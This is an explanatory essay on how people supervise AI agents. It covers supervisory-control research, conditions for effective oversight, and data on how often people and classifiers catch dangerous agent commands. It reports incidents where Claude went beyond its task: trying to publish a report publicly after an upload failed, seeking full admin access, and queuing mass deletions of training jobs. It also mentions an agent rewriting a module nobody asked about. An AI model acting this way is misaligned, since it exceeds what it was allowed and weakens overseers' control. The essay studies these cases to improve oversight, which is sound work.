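# How people learn to supervise high-stakes work done by AI, and how they teach others to do it

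## What a supervisor of an AI-run process does

Supervising an AI system means monitoring its work, with the power to correct, override or stop it. Software developers now do this with programs that write code, doctors with programs that read scans, caseworkers with programs that score benefit claims, and safety operators with driverless vehicles. Pilots have supervised autopilots for decades, and plant operators have supervised automatic controls. Much of what researchers know about this kind of work comes from studying these pilots and operators. Engineers call it supervisory control, in which a machine does the work and a person plans it, gives the instructions, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result.

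In this invented example, a developer starts the morning with two coding agents, programs that can plan a change to software, run commands and edit many files without asking at each step. One agent is to fix bugs in the part of a trading system that handles orders, and the other is to move a blog's data to a new database. Both tasks come from sessions that Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed with two different developers. Before starting either agent, the developer decides what will count as a fix, which files the agents should leave alone and which job could lead to an expensive mistake, then writes the instructions. While the agents run, the developer glances at their logs in turn. When the order-handling agent begins to rewrite a module that nobody mentioned, the developer stops it, reads what it has changed, undoes half of it and restates the task.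 The developer then adds a line to the standing instructions that tells every later agent to ask before touching that module.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, divides a supervisor's work into five functions. Planning is deciding what the machine should do by itself and when to shut it down. Teaching, which the report calls instructing, is turning the plan into commands. Monitoring is watching normal operation and making small adjustments. Intervening is stopping one task to start another, or taking emergency action by hand. Learning is working out from experience what the next plan needs. The functions feed back into one another at different speeds. Small adjustments happen almost at once, the supervisor returns to the instructions some time after a failed run, and lessons from experience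 help only with later plans.

The list of a supervisor's tasks varies from text to text. Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step, and his *Automation*, a short undated statement, does the same for diagnosis. Treating diagnosis separately is useful because a supervisor who has stopped an agent still has to find out what went wrong.

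Supervising coding agents extends the scheme further. Park and colleagues watched 19 developers with at least three years' experience work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages from the drawings and recordings: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Waiting and reviewing were not separate functions in the older list, and "update assets" covers things like the developer's new line in the standing instructions. Because the researchers showed every participant the five original functions before the drawing began, the overlap between the two schemes is weak evidence that developers naturally think in those terms, and the additions are more informative.

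Researchers disagree about how far supervisors can rely on monitoring an agent while it runs. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think they can't rely on it much. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves each action, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may miss a single reply that breaks a confidence. She therefore has to do most of her work before the run, when she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, and after it, when she reads the logs and revises what she wrote. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same difficulty but conclude that people must judge an agent's actions while it runs, because nobody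 can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and that designers must make this task manageable.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Baum and colleagues keep live intervention for cases that meet the hand-back conditions. The remaining dispute is whether a supervisor can write those conditions well enough beforehand. That is probably possible for familiar work, but it seems doubtful for a new kind of task, since the supervisor would have to name dangers that nobody has met.

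### Why the hard parts stay with the person

The standard account of why this work is difficult comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks that builds its argument step by step.

A supervisor mostly watches that the automatic system works and takes over when it doesn't. Designers think of human operators as unreliable and try to design them out, so they automate whatever they can work out how to automate. The supervisor gets the tasks that remain, which are an arbitrary collection.

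Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, and the output settles there smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long time only watching, a formerly experienced operator may perform like the novice. This loss of skill is a bigger problem because a person usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

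Knowledge fades in the same way, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors will not have. Knowledge of what the process is currently doing lasts only for a shift. Operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over an automated plant in an emergency has no time to do that.

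Bainbridge argued that even watching an automated process is hard. In laboratory studies of vigilance, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more serious problem is that a person cannot check the computer's decisions one by one as they happen, because engineers installed it to decide faster or better than a person. The person can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, but if human judgement was too poor to make them, it is unclear what qualifies it to say which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and added later in the paper that the most successful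 automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the work. Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and parts of it depend on how quickly the supervisor must act. A reactor can fail within seconds, but a proposed code change can wait until tomorrow, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The supervisor's "impossible task" is also more manageable when a result is easier to check than to produce. So for someone reviewing code or benefit decisions, having to take over suddenly matters less, while losing skill matters at least as much. For someone supervising a driverless vehicle, the whole argument applies. Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents and claim that supervising them erodes the abilities that supervision requires,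 based on separate evidence about skill loss.

### Four terms from human-factors research

Human factors is the study of how people and equipment fit together, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for what happens to supervisors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A doctor shows this bias when she sees "no fracture" on the screen and moves on without studying the X-ray. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that it is most likely when a machine performs well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer one watches. It doesn't depend on trusting the machine. After watching a fleet of driverless cars for several uneventful hours, even someone suspicious of them may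 miss one that has stopped on a level crossing. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical might therefore help with automation bias but will do little for the vigilance decrement.

Situation awareness is perceiving the facts that matter about the present situation and understanding what they mean. The developer with two agents has it if, when interrupted, he or she can say which files each agent has changed and why.

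Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. A developer with calibrated trust might skim an agent's changes to page layout, where it rarely makes mistakes, and read every line that touches payments. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which can be wrong in either direction. Operators who trust a system too little spend their time checking low-level functions, or do the job themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy also cite a 1982 study in which relative novices trusted a computer too much, handing it a task even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster.

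### What 17 developers do in practice

Most writing on the supervision of AI agents sets out what people ought to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what 17 developers said they do, in interviews of about an hour each during July and August 2025. Sixteen used coding agents at least several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The three researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The developers were skilled, had good equipment and were describing their own conduct, so the interviews probably show supervision in favourable circumstances.

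The researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

| Form | What developers did | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set permissions, listed things the agent may never delete, maintained a file of standing instructions | Little information about how the agent works; some never changed the default settings |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, cut the job into small pieces that they could test separately, sometimes wrote the crux of the code themselves | Hard to tell how much detail an agent needs, or to put the goal into words |
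| Live monitoring | Glanced at logs, treated an unusually long run as a warning sign | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong; correcting it mid-run often failed, so they stopped it and started again |
| Later review | Read the changes file by file, ran tests, had another model check the result | Unfamiliar code is slow to read, and each fix calls for a fresh review |

The division partly reflects the questions, which covered what people do before, during and after a run, and Dhanorkar and colleagues present it as a way of organising the material. Still, half of the table concerns work that a developer does before the agent starts. That fits Baum and colleagues' view that effort moves away from live watching. Live monitoring was rare among the 17 participants, but probably because the jobs they gave agents on production software were mostly small and left little to watch. One participant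 put them at a few dozen seconds to a minute each. Agents have since taken on far longer runs, so this finding is a poor guide to how people supervise those.

Of the four forms, the developers talked most about later review, and how thoroughly they reviewed depended on what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "just run wild". The same developer said that not being close to the code made even small changes slow, and that changing a font size took quite a while because someone or something else had written the file.

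The developers had settled on four shortcuts to get through the volume. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the work. They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries, file lists and explanations, expecting to notice any serious problem. And where they knew little about the subject, they trusted the agent. One of them had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit".

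Some of these shortcuts are more defensible than others. Relying on tests is quite reasonable, within limits. One participant argued that nobody need read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the customer wants. The second condition may not hold. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research that found broken patches that had passed their tests, and when the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both the tests and the code. Another developer gave one prompt to two agents and took their agreement as reassurance, but two agents can make the same mistake. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the developer relies on it most where he or she is least able to notice an error.

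The two researchers who analysed the interviews disagreed at first about how to interpret this: one saw risky shortcuts, and the other saw a way of coping. They eventually agreed that the shortcuts were imperfect but necessary. That seems right for people who have more output to review than they have time for, though it leaves open whether they should have had so much to review.

### Four conditions for effective supervision

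A person can do all of this and still have no effect on the outcome. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, proposed four conditions that supervisors must meet for their presence to reduce risk.

- Causal power: the supervisor can really change what the system does or what comes of it. A dead stop button fails this test, and so does a workplace where nobody acts on the supervisor's objections.
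- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- Self-control: the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who has not slept fails this, and so does someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly may meet the first three conditions and fail this one.

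On this account, a supervisor is effective if and only if all four conditions hold, each to the degree that the setting requires. The first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame a supervisor who has no working controls. Competence is deliberately not a separate condition. It means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it contributes to effectiveness through the other conditions, above all the second.

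Sterz and colleagues say training helps with all four. That is true but generous to training, and someone who has to develop supervisors needs a more detailed breakdown.

Training helps most with epistemic access. People who meet the system's errors in practice can get better at spotting them later, and expertise in the subject helps too, as when an experienced physician recognises a wrong diagnosis. But training can't give supervisors more time to check the work, because the employer decides how much they have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked the marks that an AI system had given to students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers across two exercises, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective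 and frustrating.

A supervisor's causal power comes almost wholly from the employer and the maker of the system. A trainer can show people how to use the controls, but only the organisation can provide working controls and the authority to use them. Self-control depends more evenly on the supervisor and the employer. People can learn to notice when their attention is slipping, but the employer decides whether they may then take a break.

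Employers heavily influence whether supervisors have fitting intentions, even though these look like a matter of character. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must bring in only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the system ranked lower. Mitchell and colleagues note that users of AI agents are often in a similar position, because the person who wants the result must also approve each step towards it. After enough approval requests, such users stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. Accountability can also backfire, because a supervisor who has to file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a bad output stand.

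Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, covers part of this. It refers to understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop the system. Sterz and colleagues match these to the first three conditions and find little that corresponds to intentions. An organisation could therefore comply with the article while giving its supervisors strong reasons not to intervene.

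The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and the group says that the links between particular factors and particular conditions still need much empirical work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) instead defines supervision as effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe. This depends on whether anyone could detect the errors, whether the supervisor is able to detect them, and whether the available interventions work. The four conditions help identify what a supervisor lacks, but only the record of harms and caught errors can show whether the supervision works.

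### Judgement, rules and technical knowledge

A supervisor can meet all four conditions and still face a difficult decision. Supervisory judgement is the ability to decide well what to check, when to step in and what to give up, where written rules do not settle these questions.

Rules settle the cases that somebody foresaw. One of the interviewed developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and enforcing such a list takes no judgement. But Bainbridge pointed out long ago that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so a plant relies on its operators to fill the gaps, and that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence. Technical knowledge, such as what a function does or how a database behaves under load, is different from knowing the rules. A supervisor without it is in the position of the developer who thought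 the Go code looked legit. But a developer can know both systems thoroughly and still spend the morning reading the wrong agent's output.

A supervisor needs judgement partly to tell whether the work serves its purpose. Baum and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of automated driving: a car can slow, merge and give way correctly and still fail its driver, who planned to arrive safely rather than quickly. A supervisor who only checked each manoeuvre against its rule would miss the failure. Human subordinates learn such purposes from colleagues and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. The supervisor of an AI agent cannot rely on this, and so has to state much that a colleague would have understood without being told.

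Suppose the order-handling agent reports in the late afternoon that it has fixed the bugs. All the tests pass, the agent has broken no rules, and the developer understands every line it changed. But the change also affects what happens when two customers cancel at the same moment, which no test covers, and the trading team wants the new version live tonight. The developer can release it now, hold it for a day, or delay it an hour to write another test. The rules don't specify which to choose, and understanding the code isn't enough to decide.

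## Choosing what to check and when to step in

The developer with the finished order-handling fix at least knows which decision matters. Usually, a supervisor first has to find the decision that matters in more output than one person can read.

Some of the best figures on how much AI work each person has to supervise come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because it has reorganised much of its own work around agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. According to Token Runner's web article about the study, *The Missing Junior* (2026), the count covers only sessions that an employee directs, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week. On those assumptions, the average employee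 has 240 hours of agent work a week to answer for, and someone who did nothing but supervise could spend ten minutes on each hour of it. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to Junghwan Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), which leaves about three minutes for each hour.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need just to read what their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

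| Department | Hours of reading a week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week would get through about 40% of the text. This estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which puts the full text at more than six million words. It probably overstates the problem in one respect, since much of what a coding agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to see. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and checking whether a line of code is right takes longer than reading it.

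Careful checking also keeps AI agents waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. A supervisor who knows that several agents are idle has a reason to hurry. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It's a good question for any employer to ask, because an idle agent may do very little harm compared with a bad approval.

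Anthropic's employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work: writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and having one agent review another's output or sort other agents' requests. Some of this work also creates more output that somebody has to trust. Meta-work's share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. An automatic classifier produced these figures from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so they describe what people use Claude for, not how they divide their working day.

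Sorting the requests is hard partly because the agents give no useful sign of which ones are urgent. One engineer complained to the researchers that a request to open a juice box arrives with the same alarm as one about a sliced finger. If a supervisor answers requests in the order they arrive, what gets checked is left to chance.

### What people catch when they approve every step

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default, showing the user a permission prompt with the command it was about to run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well this works.

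A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

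Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With a sample this large, chance would shift the testers' refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like approval fatigue, and supervisors may well need more breaks. But tiredness can explain only a small part of the failure, because testers who had barely started still missed five dangerous commands out of six. It is also uncertain how much testers got worse as sessions went on. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared. If hasty testers were more likely to reach their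 fiftieth prompt, they would account for some of the drop.

The overlap between what people and the classifier caught is more worrying than either catch rate. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These numbers imply that the classifier let 116 commands through and that people caught 6 of them, about 5%. Of the 937 that the classifier blocked, people caught 137, about 15%. So testers did worst on the commands for which a human backstop would have been useful. Six is a small number and the true rate could easily be twice as high, but these results don't support the idea that a person will catch what the classifier misses.

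Records of ordinary use are consistent with this but don't prove it. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people approve single commands by reflex and think harder about plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes skipping them as unsafe in most situations. The alternative is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little damage, but it takes effort to maintain.

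But rejection rates don't measure how reliably people catch bad commands or plans. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might reject far fewer than 3% of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another approach, or realise on reading the plan that they asked for the wrong thing. The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they approve.

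The experiment has limits. Anthropic published it in the announcement that made automated review the default for most individual and team subscribers, and the company benefits when agents run longer without interruption. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so they may have checked less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were clearly dangerous. Subtler ones would presumably have got past more people. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command simply by refusing all commands.

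Data from real sessions partly address the objection about artificial code. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, a model did the grading, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work. The 13.6% figure probably won't carry over exactly to other workplaces, but approving every step is unlikely to work well in most of them.

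### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who have used an agent for months supervise it differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent mid-task more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

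Anthropic's explanation, as The Decoder reported it, is that users change strategy as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users have learned when the work needs their attention.

They may also just have stopped paying attention. Months without an accident make approval feel pointless, whether or not the agent has become safe. The rise in interruptions is only limited evidence against this. A beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, but an experienced user who has switched the prompts off can refuse only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if both users objected to exactly the same things. The relevant figure would be the combined number of refusals and interruptions per thousand actions the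 agent takes.

Several more ordinary explanations are also possible. Claude Code required users to approve every action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that part of the change may be users setting up the tool as they had always wanted it. People who reach 750 sessions in a few months are enthusiasts, and they may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The models also improved over those months, so users may have been right to rely on the agent more in January than in October.

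Interviews give some support to both readings. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. They said they delegated work that was low-stakes or easy to verify, where they could "sniff-check" the result, and more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. That sounds like calibrated trust, but one engineer compared learning to trust Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute, taking whatever turn it suggested. Similarly, the engineer at first asked Claude for database queries, which they couldn't write themselves, but not for Python, which they could. This engineer's reliance began with unfamiliar work, the same risky shortcut that the developer with the Go code took, and then spread.

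To tell judgement from complacency, a researcher would need to know what happened after each decision. The most useful measure is the share of harmful actions that users stop, tracked in the same people as they gain experience. It should rise if their judgement is improving and fall if they are growing complacent. Researchers could measure this by planting errors or by tracing incidents back to the sessions that caused them. They could also check whether experienced users keep the prompts on for work that touches payments or customer records, since people with good judgement relax their supervision selectively rather than everywhere. Finally, they could check whether users tighten their supervision within days when a new version of the agent gets worse at something, as those who are still watching should.

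People could get better at noticing visible trouble, such as a run that takes far too long, while getting worse at noticing mistakes in a run that looks normal. I suspect this evidence is too weak to claim that both happen at once, and counts of approvals and interruptions could not show it. Those counts have also become harder to interpret since August, when automated review became the default on most plans, because a new user who never sees a prompt hasn't decided anything.

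### Two hundred prompts a day

Suppose a supervisor answers 200 permission prompts a day, one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the supervisor catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. Over 250 working days, the supervisor answers 50,000 prompts, 50 of them for dangerous commands, and approves about 43 of those 50.

A dangerous command turns up about once a week, or once in 1,000 prompts. The chance that any single prompt is both dangerous and approved is 0.001 × 0.864, or 0.000864. The chance of approving at least one dangerous prompt in a week is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000864)^1000, or about 58%.

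A supervisor who works through all 200 prompts in one sitting catches fewer dangerous commands. If the catch rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the other 150, it averages 8%, or 4 catches a year. If breaks restored attention completely, the rate would stay at 17% and the supervisor would catch 8 or 9 a year, but would still approve more than 40 dangerous commands.

The supervisor could still look attentive. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts turns down 1,500 a year, and at most 7 of those rejections involve a dangerous command. A manager who counted the rejections would learn almost nothing about safety.

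The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and the totals rise and fall with it. At one in 10,000, the supervisor would approve about 4 dangerous commands a year. That might be tolerable if each one took an afternoon to repair, but intolerable if one could publish patients' records.

### Four ways to spend the same twenty minutes

The supervisor in the example spends six seconds on each approval prompt, which adds up to 20 minutes a day that could be spent on something else.

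When a person spends only six seconds checking each step, their consent means little, even though nothing runs without it. Spending a full minute on each prompt would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A classifier can check every step with less human time, and at the rate in Anthropic's experiment it would stop 44 or 45 of the 50 dangerous commands. Having a person check every prompt as well would add very little. Testers caught 6 commands in 1,053 that the classifier had missed. In this example, that would mean one extra catch every three and a half years, with roughly 290 hours spent clicking over that time.

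Checking plans is a better use of a supervisor's time than checking individual actions if the main worry is that the agent will do the wrong job. There are far fewer plans to check, and they deal with purpose and scope, which the supervisor usually understands better than the agent. Checking plans also suits the way people already divide the work. Anthropic's economic researchers analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

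The weakness of reviewing plans is that an agent can depart from a good one. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the automated reviewer blocked it. A supervisor who had read the plan would have correctly approved it and had no warning that Claude would try to make the report public.

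Sampling means picking some finished work at random and examining it closely. It is a poor way to prevent harm. If the supervisor studies 10 of the day's 200 actions for two minutes each, on average 95% of the dangerous commands go unexamined, and the rest have already run. Sampling is more useful for measuring how common faults are. If one change in 20 has some ordinary fault, such as a missing test, a supervisor who examines 59 changes, which takes six days at 10 a day, has a 95% chance of coming across at least one faulty change.

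Detecting rare dangers takes much larger samples. As a rough rule, if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. To conclude that fewer than one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the supervisor would need 3,000 clean checks, or 300 working days, and the rule assumes that he or she recognises every dangerous command. At the testers' catch rate, the supervisor would need about 22,000 clean checks. A supervisor can make better use of a small sample by drawing more of it from unfamiliar work and from the first days after a model update, as long as some of it stays random so that the checks can also find faults in work that everyone believes is safe.

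The fourth option is to review only actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's graders used a scale of harm that shows how actions might be ranked. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Suppose 4 of the 200 daily commands are hard to reverse, and all the dangerous ones are among them. The supervisor can then spend five minutes on each, and one in 20 of the commands reviewed is dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

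This is probably the best use of the 20 minutes, though the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of routine ones, so their results don't show how well people handle four serious decisions a day. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure personally. That advice is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6% unless people review much better when they have fewer decisions and more time, and someone should test that before relying on it.

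Someone or something also has to decide which actions need the supervisor's approval. A fixed list can cover commands that delete, publish, pay or change access rights, but it can miss a harmless-looking script that does any of these. A classifier can take context into account and keep the number of requests low. The makers of the coding tool Cursor report that their classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption for the user. However, the supervisor isn't asked about actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

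Whether a mistake can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices it. A developer can undo a rounding error in an invoicing program in a minute on the day it appears. After three months, the company has overcharged thousands of customers, and some have closed their accounts. The same is true of a benefits system that underpays a small group of claimants by a few pounds a week. No single action in either case would be classed as irreversible, so a supervisor who reserves review for irreversible actions also needs to sample everything else regularly.

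### Signs that call for a closer look

Besides choosing in advance what to check, supervisors have to decide when to step into a run that is already going. The report that nearly became public illustrates this decision, as do two more incidents inside Anthropic, both stopped by the automated reviewer. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors.

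Any of these commands could be appropriate for a different task. An administrator may have good reason to grant full control, and engineers publish code every day. The problem was that the actions went far beyond the assigned task, which a supervisor can see only by keeping that task in mind while reading the command. It makes sense to look closely when an agent asks for more access than the job needs, acts on far more things than the job involves, or improvises after a failure. A caseworker could apply the same test to a program that was supposed to update a claimant's address but has suspended the payment.

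Supervisors still need experience in the subject, because some proposals fit the task perfectly but are dangerous. No list of warning signs would have flagged one of Claude's solutions that a security engineer at Anthropic described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest.

Once something looks wrong, the supervisor has to decide whether to halt the agent or let it finish and inspect the result. That depends partly on how disruptive a halt would be and partly on whether the next step can be undone. If the order-handling agent starts to rewrite a module that nobody mentioned, and tonight's update would release the change to customers, the developer should stop it and read the code. If the blog agent rearranges a page template on a test copy of the site, the developer can let it finish and check the result later.

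## Deciding when to stop work that is paying off

Stopping an agent that is working in the wrong module sets the work back a few minutes. The decision is harder when the work is going well and other people are waiting for it, as with the order-handling fix that the trading team wants live tonight. Delaying the release will certainly cause some loss, while the danger of going ahead is only a possibility.

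David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, uses the term "sacrifice decision" for giving up output, time or money now because the risk of harm may have risen. The notes to a 2025 interview with him, Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, give the example of a NASA spacewalk during which a little water leaked into an astronaut's suit. People explained the leak away, and on a later spacewalk an astronaut nearly drowned. NASA could have postponed the later spacewalk until it knew where the water came from, but the delay would have looked like a waste if the leak had turned out to be trivial.

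People often make the opposite sacrifice, giving up some safety to save time. IAWF's *Success and sacrificing decisions in the field* describes a road crew whose traffic controllers were two hours and 15 minutes late. The crew was due at its next site, so it phoned the boss and asked whether it could just run across the road and pull off the tape. The boss agreed. The cars were still 100 yards away, and everyone had a sensible reason for taking the risk.

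Hollnagel, in *The ETTO Principle*, treats such choices as a normal part of work. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People have limited time and effort to divide between preparing an activity and doing it, so they can never maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, and an activity fails without a minimum of each. Hollnagel suggests insisting on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another and the handover is critical. Insisting on it everywhere would severely reduce productivity without necessarily making anyone safer. The critical handover comes when a change goes live, for the developer, or when a program's score stops somebody's payment, in a benefits office.

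### Why output usually wins

In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) distinguishes acute goals, such as output and efficiency, from chronic goals, such as safety. When pressure to meet acute goals rises, people cut the tasks that serve chronic ones, and safety margins shrink in ways that are hard to see.

A benefits manager sees every evening how many claims the office has processed. If caseworkers check less this week, the number goes up, and the manager usually sees no other effect. A wrongly stopped payment may lead to an appeal months later, in another department. Each small cut in checking therefore seems harmless, and the manager has no obvious point at which to reverse the trend.

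Woods adds that safety investments are "most important when least affordable", because margins shrink when everyone is busiest. He also describes a trap for people whose job is to raise safety concerns. They discourage production but have no answer when managers ask how to fix the problem within deadline and budget, so managers learn to work around them. A supervisor who can propose something between stopping and carrying on is harder to ignore.

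### A threshold for stopping

Let *p* be the probability that continuing causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the loss from stopping. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while stopping has a certain loss of *C*, assuming it removes the danger. The supervisor should therefore stop when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose holding the order-handling fix for a day costs £2,000 in lost business and a serious fault in it would cost £1,000,000. The threshold is 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%, so the developer should release tonight only if at least 99.8% sure that the change is safe.

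Nobody can feel the difference between a 0.1% risk and a 0.5% risk, so the threshold is more useful as a standard of evidence. The developer would need about 1,500 comparable releases without a serious fault to conclude, by the rule of thumb for clean samples, that the risk is below 0.2%. A set of passed tests is much weaker evidence than that if none of them covers the case in question. But a developer who held every release because a disaster was imaginable would never release anything. Here the developer has a specific reason for doubt, because no test covers two customers cancelling at once.

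The developer can also spend an hour writing the missing test. Suppose the hour costs £100, the test would catch the fault nine times in ten, and catching it would delay the release by a day.

| Choice | Cost if there is no fault | Average cost if there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Release tonight | £0 | £1,000,000 |
| Write the test first | £100 | £101,900 |
| Hold for a day | £2,000 | £2,000 |

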